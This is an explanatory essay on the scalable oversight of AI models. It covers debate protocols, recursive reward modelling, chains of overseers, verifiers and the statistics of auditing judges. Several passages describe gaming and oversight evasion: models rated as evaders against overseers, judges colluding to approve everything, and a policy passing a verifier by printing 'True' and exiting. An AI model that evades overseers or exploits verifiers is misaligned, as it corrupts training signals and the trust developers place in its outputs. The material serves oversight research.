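When models did all the work, critiques at every level struggled to beat the first answers. Wen and colleagues then looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in some samples but in fewer than 70% of them. The unweighted averages over five datasets are:

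| Model | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.2% | 31.2% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.0% | 32.1% | 31.7% | 32.8% |

The first critique brings nearly all the improvement. Two further levels lowered Gemma's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised Qwen's by 0.6. Some of the improvement from the first critique may be chance, because questions selected for poor answers tend to get better answers on another attempt.

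Separating the results by whether the texts each level received were right helps to explain this. When only one of the two texts was right, Qwen reached the right answer 55.5% of the time as a critic, 55.7% at the second level and 52.3% at the third. Gemma improved from 42.3% to 51.1%, which is still about what picking one of the two texts at random would achieve. When both texts were wrong, Qwen corrected them at most 1.6% of the time at any level. Gemma corrected 13.6% of such pairs as a critic but only 2.7% at the third level. An error that both texts share therefore almost always goes uncorrected, as in the earlier calculation of where a stack of checkers stops improving. Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

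### Recursion that makes the question smaller

The judge at each level in these experiments has to answer the original question. The person at the top still has to choose between options A and D, but with six texts to read instead of two. Because the question never gets smaller, no number of levels guarantees that it becomes easy enough for a weak judge, and the chain ends when the developer stops adding levels.

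Other proposals break the question into smaller ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes *recursive reward modelling*, in which a person trains a series of models and uses each one to help evaluate the next. In the paper's example, a model writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels would take too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper's job is narrower than writing a novel, and a person can train the helpers by evaluating their work directly. If a helper's job is still too hard to evaluate, other helpers can take on parts of it.

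The process can end because the tasks get simpler until a person can evaluate them unaided. Leike and colleagues compare this with mathematical induction, in which a first case and a rule for moving to the next case together prove every case. The comparison depends on several conditions:

- Evaluating a result has to be easier than producing it.
- The smaller tasks must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot is original, training may change that aspect of the novel in any direction.
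- Mistakes must not grow from one model to the next. The paper leaves this as an open question, and suggests ensembles or models trained to look for errors as possible remedies.

### Debate and the smallest disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) responds to the same regress by having two models, each rewarded for winning, argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can assess.

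One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to divide the range in half and give a count for each half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
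| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | none at 14, 1 at 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. A range of about a million numbers would have to be halved only 20 times, and the judge would still test just one number.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

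The judge also needs to read very little. In a proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a computation built from s elementary yes-or-no operations, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

About a million operations require 23 bits. Twenty of them identify where the judge should look, and the other three are the disputed result and the two values it came from.

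These results assume that a false claim always contains a smaller false claim, that the honest debater can find it, and that the judge is right about the last step. A claimed count of primes meets the first condition, but a claim that one essay is more helpful than another may not, because two people can agree on every detail and still weigh them differently. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also has less to check when a critique names a faulty step, but a critique that reports no fault leaves the whole proof unchecked.

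### When nobody can find the false step

The assumption that an honest debater can find the false step fails in the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime. Alice nevertheless claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

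If Alice divides each claim into q parts over d rounds and Bob has to guess, he will find a single false claim at the bottom in only one of q^d debates, or about one in a million with two parts and 20 rounds. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step is correct. The problem also came up, unplanned, in earlier experiments on debate. To solve it, the debaters could write out the whole argument in steps a person can check, but that gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

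In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the false step. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if Bob's later estimates show that he was wrong in that direction. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with human judgement instead.

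Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each one a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't pick a subclaim where she knows this estimate is far too high or far too low, so she earns very little. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by being suitably uncertain about every subclaim.

But an honest argument may also have steps that Bob doubts. The protocol accepts such an argument only if it is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a constant. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. In a proof that needs all of its q steps, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion,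 so ρ = q.

For stable arguments of depth d, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds:

honest Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she gets right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first bound holds for nearly all questions on which Alice can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. The second holds even for unstable arguments if Bob uses the right strategy. The term η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. If η is small enough, an Alice who is right on 60% of questions earns at most a little over 60% of the honest minimum, so training should favour correct answers.

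Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With four subclaims per round and five rounds, random guessing would find a single false claim about once in 1,024 debates. If ρ is 2, prover-estimator debate begins to give a useful signal after on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates. In a proof that needs every step, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker might handle such claims instead.

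There are several obstacles to building a working system from the theorem. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims but about 17 million for eight. The proof constructs a suitable Bob using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The protocol also rejects a true claim if Alice can find only an unstable argument for it. The paper reports no experiments. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

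### Chains of increasingly capable overseers

A long chain can fail even if each step is easier than the whole task, because every step has to succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. One failure in this chain puts an untrustworthy system in charge of the next step, whereas a stack of meta-judges can recover if a later layer catches an earlier mistake.

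The model gives each system separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. The chance that one overseer succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower succeeds about 9% of the time. Both ratings depend on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' choices between chatbots. The relationship is a straight line with a flat stretch at each end, where a system is too weak to do the task or can't get any better at it.

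In the simplest case, both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let G be the total gap in general ability, and let A be the overseer's advantage over an evader of equal ability. Splitting the gap into n equal steps then gives

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

More steps make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives these success rates:

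| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step is best and each extra step makes failure more likely. If it has an advantage, two steps help slightly and four are too many. The best number of steps rises with the size of the gap, and in some cases Engels and colleagues calculate, splitting the gap raises the chance of success from about 5% to 95%.

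They estimated the ratings in four test settings and chose the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for judging debates, and 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% in the other three settings. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Wider gaps generally lowered the rates.

These are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is 51% if they are independent, but 80% if they always succeed or fail together. The chance could also be lower than 51% if success at one step made the next one harder. Measuring how the steps depend on each other would require running a whole chain, with each newly approved system overseeing the next.

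## What can end the regress

Adding overseers to a chain still leaves the last one unchecked. Philosophers have faced a similar regress of reasons for about two thousand years. If someone gives a reason for a claim, a sceptic can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. According to arguments attributed to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic of about the first century, there are only three possible outcomes. The chain of reasons continues for ever, loops back to a claim already in it, or stops at something people accept without further proof. In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair.

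### Three outcomes and three designs

A developer can put a third model above the meta-judge, and a fourth above that, but cannot add models forever. The chain ends at whichever model was added last, and being last is no reason to think that model more reliable than the others.

Meta-Rewarding uses one model as answerer, judge and meta-judge. This creates a loop, because training the judge on the meta-judge's choices also changes the meta-judge.

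An anchor stops the chain. The developer accepts it without asking another model to approve it, although experts make mistakes and software has bugs.

Albert concluded that none of the three outcomes gives certainty. He thought people could still stop asking for reasons wherever they liked, provided they were ready to reopen the question. This suits a developer, who needs an acceptable error rate rather than certainty. An imperfect anchor is useful if it is more reliable than the models it corrects and someone can challenge it, as Liu and colleagues did with some of their benchmark's labels.

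### When agreement counts as support

Coherentist philosophers reject the idea that justification has to run in a line from one reason to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, in which a whole system of beliefs is justified if its parts fit together well enough. Following C. I. Lewis, it also gives the example of several witnesses in court, who may together justify a verdict that no single testimony could support. Applied to AI judges, the argument would be that no model has to stand above the rest if many different checks agree.

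How much agreement is worth depends on the checks. Suppose each check independently approves a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. After n approvals,

odds that the answer is correct = odds beforehand × (a/b)^n

This is the same calculation as for stacked filters. The table starts from even odds and shows the chance that an answer is correct after five approvals.

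| Five checks | Approve a correct answer | Approve a wrong answer | Chance the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each slightly reliable | 60% | 40% | 88% |
| Independent, each no better than chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exact copies of one slightly reliable check | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The middle row illustrates a result that Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, takes from formal epistemology. Agreement doesn't make a claim more likely to be true unless each witness has some "individual credibility". Roche argues that this doesn't refute coherentism, since coherentists can accept that witnesses have some credibility of their own. The last row adds the practical condition that the checks have to be at least partly independent.

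Agreement is most convincing when the witnesses could have made many different mistakes. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives the example of witnesses who all say that Smith committed a crime, which would be surprising if they were lying. Agreement on a wrong answer is less surprising among language models, because Kim and colleagues found that they tend to make the same mistakes. A judge that can only pass or fail an answer has one way to be wrong, so two such judges that are both wrong will always agree.

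The best-known objection to coherentism is that a system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still have no connection to the world. A related one is that two incompatible systems can be equally coherent. Three judges that all reward long answers could agree with one another as closely as three that all reward accurate answers, so we couldn't use agreement to choose between the two groups.

Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often class these theories as weak foundationalism, in which coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but can't create that support. Language models' judgments have some initial support of this kind because the models learned from human writing, and most judges beat chance on most subjects. But judges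 that share a bias can all do worse than chance on the answers that trigger it, and only items with known answers show where this happens. Agreement among varied checks can therefore reduce the need for such items but can't replace them.

### Guards who watch one another

Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture on the design of economic institutions, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, discusses the same regress. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that guarding wives was useless because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards would need a third, and Hurwicz remarks that an infinite supply of guardians "is not usually available".

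One of Hurwicz's solutions is a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three guards are enough and none of them goes unwatched. Hurwicz says the circle works provided that watching a guard makes that guard truthful.

The condition is harder to meet with AI judges. Hurwicz's guards might be dishonest, but they can presumably see whether the treasure is still there. A model may approve an answer with a wrong dose because it can't recognise the mistake. Rewards can encourage a guard to report a theft it has seen, but they can't get a fault reported if no model in the circle detects it.

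The circle can also fail through collusion. Hurwicz describes officials who took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share on to their own supervisors. Three models that were each rewarded for the next one's approval might also end up approving everything. The bribery ended when senior judicial officials set up a sting operation, which also advanced their careers. A developer can imitate a sting by planting faults in some answers and checking whether the judge reports them. The developer already knows the right verdict on those faults, so this small part of the checking doesn't need another judge.

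Hurwicz's other solutions use something outside the circle, and each resembles a kind of anchor:

- Mechanical devices need no guard. His example is a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by an unauthorised exit. Tests and proof checkers are the nearest equivalent.
- Some people follow the rules because of their own ethics and have enough power or respect to influence others. Hurwicz calls them intervenors. Developers rely on expert graders in a similar way.
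- Voters can remove supervisors who fail to control corrupt officials. They have both the power and an incentive to act, because the law is there to protect them.

Like voters, users of an AI system have a stake in the result, but they can remove a bad judge only if they notice its mistakes. A patient who asks about a drug, for example, may not know that the answer left out a warning.

### Where existing pipelines stop

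Most of the meta-judges described so far depend on labels or critiques written by people. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a critic that also learns from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The K2 model itself acts as the critic. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, it compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the resulting rankings determine the reward. Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic on preference data, then kept updating the critic during reinforcement learning with K2's answers to the checkable tasks.

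The table compares K2's anchor with those of four earlier designs.

| Pipeline | Anchor | What the anchor certifies | What it leaves to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM's filter (Liu and colleagues) | Preference labels | Which answer to a training question is better | Whether the reasons in a critique are sound |
| Meta-Rewarding | Human-ranked answers behind the starting examples | That the grades in those examples fit the human rankings | Every judgement in the four rounds that follow |
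| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | Expert scores for proofs and ratings for critiques | How good the sampled proofs are, and whether the faults reported in the rated critiques exist | Finding faults that no critique reports, and all the labels in the last two rounds |
| MetaRM (Wang and colleagues) | Human critiques | Which points a reviewer considered important | Matching the judge's points to the reviewer's, and predicting the score where no human critique exists |
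| K2's critic (*Kimi K2*) | Tasks with checkable results | That an answer to such a task is correct | Ranking stories, essays and other open-ended answers |

Some anchors keep correcting the models for longer than others. Nothing in Meta-Rewarding's loop corrects the judge if it drifts from the human rankings. K2 also judges its own answers, but its critic receives newly checked results throughout training, which should limit drift on tasks where results can be checked.

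Moonshot also claims that the critic's progress on checkable tasks improves its judgement on tasks without a checkable result. This is plausible for some skills. A critic that learns to find a false step in a proof may also get better at finding a weak argument in an essay. But it can't learn from mathematics problems how to judge whether a story is moving, and it could learn to ignore length in mathematics while still rewarding longer essays.

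DeepSeek's results are a reason for caution, because the scalar baseline beat the critique-writing judge on checkable answers but did worse on helpfulness and harmlessness. Those were two different models, so the comparison doesn't test whether a skill transfers within a single model. Moonshot credits its method with gains in creative writing and other areas, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a critic that didn't receive the updates. A direct test of the claim would be to have both critics rank stories that people had already ranked.

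Even K2's "verifiable" rewards depend partly on models. A program checks instructions about length or style, but a language model judges those that need more interpretation. Moonshot also checks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another model looks for factual statements that the supplied context doesn't support. If the critic learns from these tasks too, part of its anchor consists of other models' verdicts.

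### What tests and proof checkers settle

Tests and formal proof checkers come closest to Hurwicz's mechanical devices. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected results, so it covers only those inputs. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. A proof that passes covers every case of the statement it proves.

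Both establish only the claim someone has written down. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, but the tests check only that the output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list will pass every test, because an empty list is never out of order.

The same can happen with a formal proof. Suppose someone wants a result about the whole numbers between 5 and 10, but a slip turns the formal statement into "every whole number above 10 and below 5 is prime." No such number exists, so the statement is true and a proof checker will accept a very short proof of it. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about the numbers between 5 and 10.

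Someone therefore has to compare the formal claim with the intended one. A proof checker can't do this because the intended claim exists only in ordinary language or in someone's mind. The comparison matters even more when the policy writes both the formal statement and the proof, because rewarding accepted proofs favours statements that are easy to prove.

### Checking the verifiers in ComBench

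*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much work this comparison can take. The benchmark contains 100 olympiad-level combinatorics problems. For half of them, a model has to write a proof and also produce an explicit object, such as a colouring or a graph. A Python verifier written for that problem then checks the object.

The verifier can expose gaps in a fluent proof. On one problem, GPT-5.5's proof relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" that it never fully described. A language model graded the proof 6 out of 7, but GPT-5.5 failed to produce an object the verifier accepted, and the final score dropped to 1.

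A problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much a verifier can settle. Two companies each run k cable cars between n² stations on a mountain, with rules about where the cars start and finish. A company links two stations if passengers can ride up from one to the other on its cars, changing if necessary. Contestants had to find the smallest k that guarantees a pair of stations linked by both companies. The answer is n² − n + 1, which is 1,057 when n is 33. The construction task is to find a layout for n = 33 with 1,056 cars per company and no such pair.

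An accepted layout establishes only that 1,056 cars are too few when n is 33. The claim that 1,057 are enough, and any claim about other values of n, depends on the written proof, which Gemini 3.1 Pro grades. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 of its grades from across the benchmark by hand. They accepted 45, found four debatable and rejected one.

A verifier can also check the wrong thing. Suppose the cable-car verifier compared only single cars and ignored journeys that use several. If company A ran cars from station 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and company B ran one from 1 to 3, both companies would link stations 1 and 3, but the verifier would find no car in common and accept the layout. The task description can be wrong too. If it required at least 1,000 cars per company, a model could satisfy it without showing that 1,056 are too few. Zhang and colleagues call this second error "target drift",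 meaning that the construction task specifies a weaker, stronger or different object than the original problem requires.

They check for both kinds of error in several stages:

1. An expert specifies the object the task should ask for, and the record includes a correct example.
2. A language model drafts the task description, and people review it.
3. After an automatic step writes the verifier, a language model helps to compare the original problem, the task description, the example and the code. The audit passes the record or sends it back, depending on whether the fault lies in the task description or in the verifier.
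4. The verifier has to accept the correct example, and people then inspect the record once more.

The third stage brings back the regress, because a language model now helps to check the program that was meant to replace a model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues classified 2,945 model-written proofs that fell short of full marks or couldn't be scored. In a fifth of them, the main fault was that the model had proved a different statement, optimised the wrong quantity or used a wrong final value. A model that audits task descriptions could misread the problem in similar ways.

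Running the correct example helps find a verifier that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. The faulty cable-car verifier would accept the correct example, because if no pair is linked by both companies, the companies can't share a car either. To find the fault, someone has to read the code or try incorrect layouts. The final human inspection includes checking whether the verifier rejects plausible but invalid objects.

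The published cable-car verifier appears to have a weakness unrelated to the mathematics. It runs the submitted layout as Python code, and a submission passes if the verifier prints "True". A submission that printed "True" and then ended the program would pass without containing a layout, unless the surrounding system prevented it. An audit could miss this because the mathematical conditions in the code match the problem. The weakness probably matters little in a benchmark that samples each model four times, but a policy in training could discover it.

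Verifiers can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may work out a sound construction and still fail because its answer isn't in the required format.

People still make the final judgement about whether a verifier matches its problem, but each judgement covers many answers. Ten models wrote four solutions to each of the 50 construction problems, so the 50 verifiers graded 2,000 attempts. A mistake in one verifier could affect 40 of them. If a developer used that verifier as a training reward, it might grade many thousands of answers, and training would favour those that exploited the mistake.

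## Auditing a chain of judges with few human labels

When no program can check the answers, people have to read some of the accepted ones. They have time for only a small fraction, so the human check is a sampling problem.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a share f of the answers that a chain of judges accepts are bad. The chance that n random checks all land on good answers is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer, a developer therefore needs

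n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Share of accepted answers that are bad | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A training run that accepts a million answers needs hardly any more checks than one that accepts fifty thousand. If 598 checks find no bad answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the accepted answers are bad.

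Measuring the share of bad answers takes more checks than detecting a problem. If 2% of answers are bad, an audit of 149 finds three on average, but that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Estimating a 2% share to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 checks.

The formula also assumes that the expert recognises every bad answer. Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify partly on a collection of 200 proofs that mathematicians had labelled step by step. The mathematicians had found no faulty step in 42 of the proofs, but when Nie and colleagues re-examined the collection, they found flaws in five of those 42, and another expert agreed. If an expert notices a bad answer with probability h, f in the formula becomes f · h. With h at 70%, detecting a 2% share of bad answers takes 213 checks instead of 149.

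### Which answers to check

False acceptances occur only among accepted answers, so the sample should come from those. It should also come from the current policy, because training changes which bad answers the policy writes. The judges in Wang's experiments passed a much larger share of wrong answers by the end of training, and an audit of only the early answers would have missed this increase.

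People who review only the answers on which the judge and the meta-judge disagree will find errors, since at least one model must be wrong about each answer, but they will miss the errors that both models make. Suppose the judge accepts 10,000 answers, of which 200 are bad, and the meta-judge rejects 500 of the 10,000, including 80 of the bad ones. An expert who reads all 500 finds the 80 and may conclude that the system works well. The other 120 bad answers are among the 9,500 that both models accepted, which the expert never reads.

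About 1.3% of those 9,500 answers are bad, so 236 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading disagreements is still a good way to correct individual verdicts and to see how often the meta-judge objects without reason. But if the two models shared every error, every disagreement would be a false alarm, and reading them would reveal none of the judge's errors.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

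Instead of looking for bad answers, a developer may want to know how many of the policy's answers are correct overall. Model verdicts can reduce the number of labels this takes. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a large set of judge verdicts for a first estimate and a small set of expert labels to correct it:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the labelled set

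Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200 and pass 168 of them. The judge passes 180 of the same 200, wrongly accepting 14 and wrongly rejecting 2. Its pass rate on this sample is 12/200, or 6 percentage points, too high. Subtracting 6 points from 90% gives an estimate that experts would pass 84% of the 10,000 answers.

The 200 labels alone would also have given 84%, but with a standard error of 2.6 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, about what 340 labels would give without a judge. It is more precise because the judge and the experts agree on most answers, so the correction varies less from sample to sample than the labels do. With a poor judge, the correction can vary more than the labels. A weighted version of the method relies less on the judge in that case, and with the best weight it is never less precise than the labels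 alone.

### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much a judge can contribute. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', then even with unlimited judge verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then consider a judge that is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own, meaning that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

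A judge that meets the condition is weaker than it may seem. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a program that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time, and a judge that meets the condition agrees with them no more often than that. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves labels. If 95% of a model's answers are correct and a judge passes 95% of them at random, it agrees with the experts about 91% of the time and has no overall bias, but it saves no labels.

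The proof also assumes that scores are pass or fail, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will go wrong. For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference, though not for every unbiased method.

In their experiments, the largest possible gain was often well below two. They calculated this limit from correlations measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail scores, the limit exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier applications of prediction-powered inference had rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

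A meta-judge doesn't remove this limit, because the theorem covers any pass-or-fail score, including the final verdict of a chain. Adding one helps if it raises the chain's correlation with the experts. If the chain makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. The chain is most likely to be this accurate where judging is easier than answering, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

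The method also helps less in an audit of accepted answers, because the chain has given them all the same verdict, and that verdict can't help separate good answers from bad ones. A developer would need a score that varies among them, such as the share of sampled critiques that approved each answer.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a different approach and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The basic relationship is

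pass rate = t · c + u · (1 − c)

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers the judge passes, and u is the share of wrong answers it passes. In the earlier example, t is about 99% and u about 44%, so a pass rate of 90% again gives c = 84%. But if the policy learns to get 60% of its wrong answers accepted, the same pass rate means that only 77% are correct. Old error rates would hide the decline, and only new labels would reveal it.

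### Reviewing everything that passes

Sampling suits a training run with far too many accepted answers to read. When a model searches for a proof of an open conjecture, few enough candidates may pass for experts to read them all. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for this case. Their objective, *one-sided verification*, is to reject as many flawed solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of valid ones. They set this limit because valid solutions are rare and rejecting one may mean losing a discovery.

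Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of flawed candidates the system rejects, and w the share of valid ones it rejects. The number of expert reviews for each valid solution found is then

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − w))

The table applies this formula to the rejection rates for gpt-oss-120b, assuming that one candidate in a hundred is valid and that each method loses 5% of the valid ones.

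| Method | Reviews per valid solution, competition problems | Reviews per valid solution, research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Vote on the whole proof | 65 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 32 | 45 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 12 | 40 |

On average over three test sets, OSVerify sent people 46% fewer flawed proofs than the vote did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator.

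These rates are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each rejection threshold using the valid proofs in the test set, which a developer with new problems couldn't do. They therefore ran a further test in which they set the threshold on 100 valid proofs of other competition problems, again aiming to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The untrained OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. The vote rejected nothing, because even rejecting only on a unanimous vote didn't meet the 5% target.

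Known valid proofs matter here because valid proofs that were wrongly rejected are very hard to find by sampling the rejected candidates. With the untrained system's figures for research-level problems, only about one rejected candidate in 1,150 would be valid. Experts would have to review about 3,400 rejected candidates to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Nie and colleagues also ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI models had missed. One of that paper's authors also worked on OSVerify. Nie and colleagues don't say how many of the system's objections the experts dismissed, so readers can't estimate how much effort using it would take.

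### Planting known errors

If 1% of accepted answers are bad, an expert has to read about 1,000 of them to find ten. Auditors can study the judge with less expert time by planting faults in good answers, as in the sting described earlier, and counting how many of the tampered answers the chain accepts. If it accepts 10 of 100, its miss rate for that kind of fault is probably between 5% and 18%. An expert has to create or approve the faults but doesn't have to search for them.

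Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2024 to develop CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a good critique should mention.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), by the economist David Rahman, gives another reason for planting faults. A monitor who watches a diligent worker has almost nothing to report, and can save effort by saying that all is well without looking. In Rahman's solution, the employer sometimes secretly tells the worker to slack off and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell when this will happen, and so has a reason to keep looking.

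A judge in training can face a similar incentive. If 99% of the policy's answers are good, a judge that passes everything is right 99% of the time and earns nearly full reward. If a fifth of the answers contain planted faults, the same judge is right only about 79% of the time and can gain much more reward by learning to find faults. But as with Hurwicz's guards, a reward can't help a judge that can't recognise the fault.

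Planted faults test a judge only on the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. A person who tampers with a proof will probably change a sign or delete a case, and may never think of the weakness in the judge that a policy discovers by trial and error. Some faults are also hard to create by editing a good answer, such as an argument that is wrong from its first line but consistent throughout. An edit that clashes with the surrounding text may be easy to spot, which would make the judge look better than it is.

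The main difference between planted faults and the bad answers that arise in training is that training favours bad answers that fool the judge, whereas nobody has selected planted faults for that. A judge that misses few planted faults can therefore still accept a large share of the bad answers in training. The test also doesn't show how common bad answers are, so a developer still needs a random sample of what the policy writes to estimate that.

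### Why a validated judge goes stale

Developers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as people do. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that these models usually differ widely in quality, while a developer uses the judge to compare versions that are nearly the same. They measured agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

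For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, τ was 0.869 over all pairs but only 0.196 for pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. Excluding ties, the judge and the people agreed on about 93% of all pairs and about 60% of the close ones. For Arena-Hard, τ fell from 0.773 to 0.207. Meta-Rewarding was tested on both benchmarks, and some of the gains from training the judge were under two points. Differences that small are weak evidence of which version people would prefer.

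Some of the disagreement may come from the human data, because Chatbot Arena's ranking is least certain for models of similar quality. Even so, the high overall figure doesn't show that the judge is reliable on close comparisons. Xu and colleagues recommend validating a judge on pairs as close as those it will have to compare.

A judge can also become less reliable when the systems it evaluates change. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), argues this for search engines and systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on existing systems, and developers then build similar judges into new systems to rank documents or filter training data. The new systems produce output that the judge scores highly, so the scores partly measure how well the systems have copied the judge's preferences.

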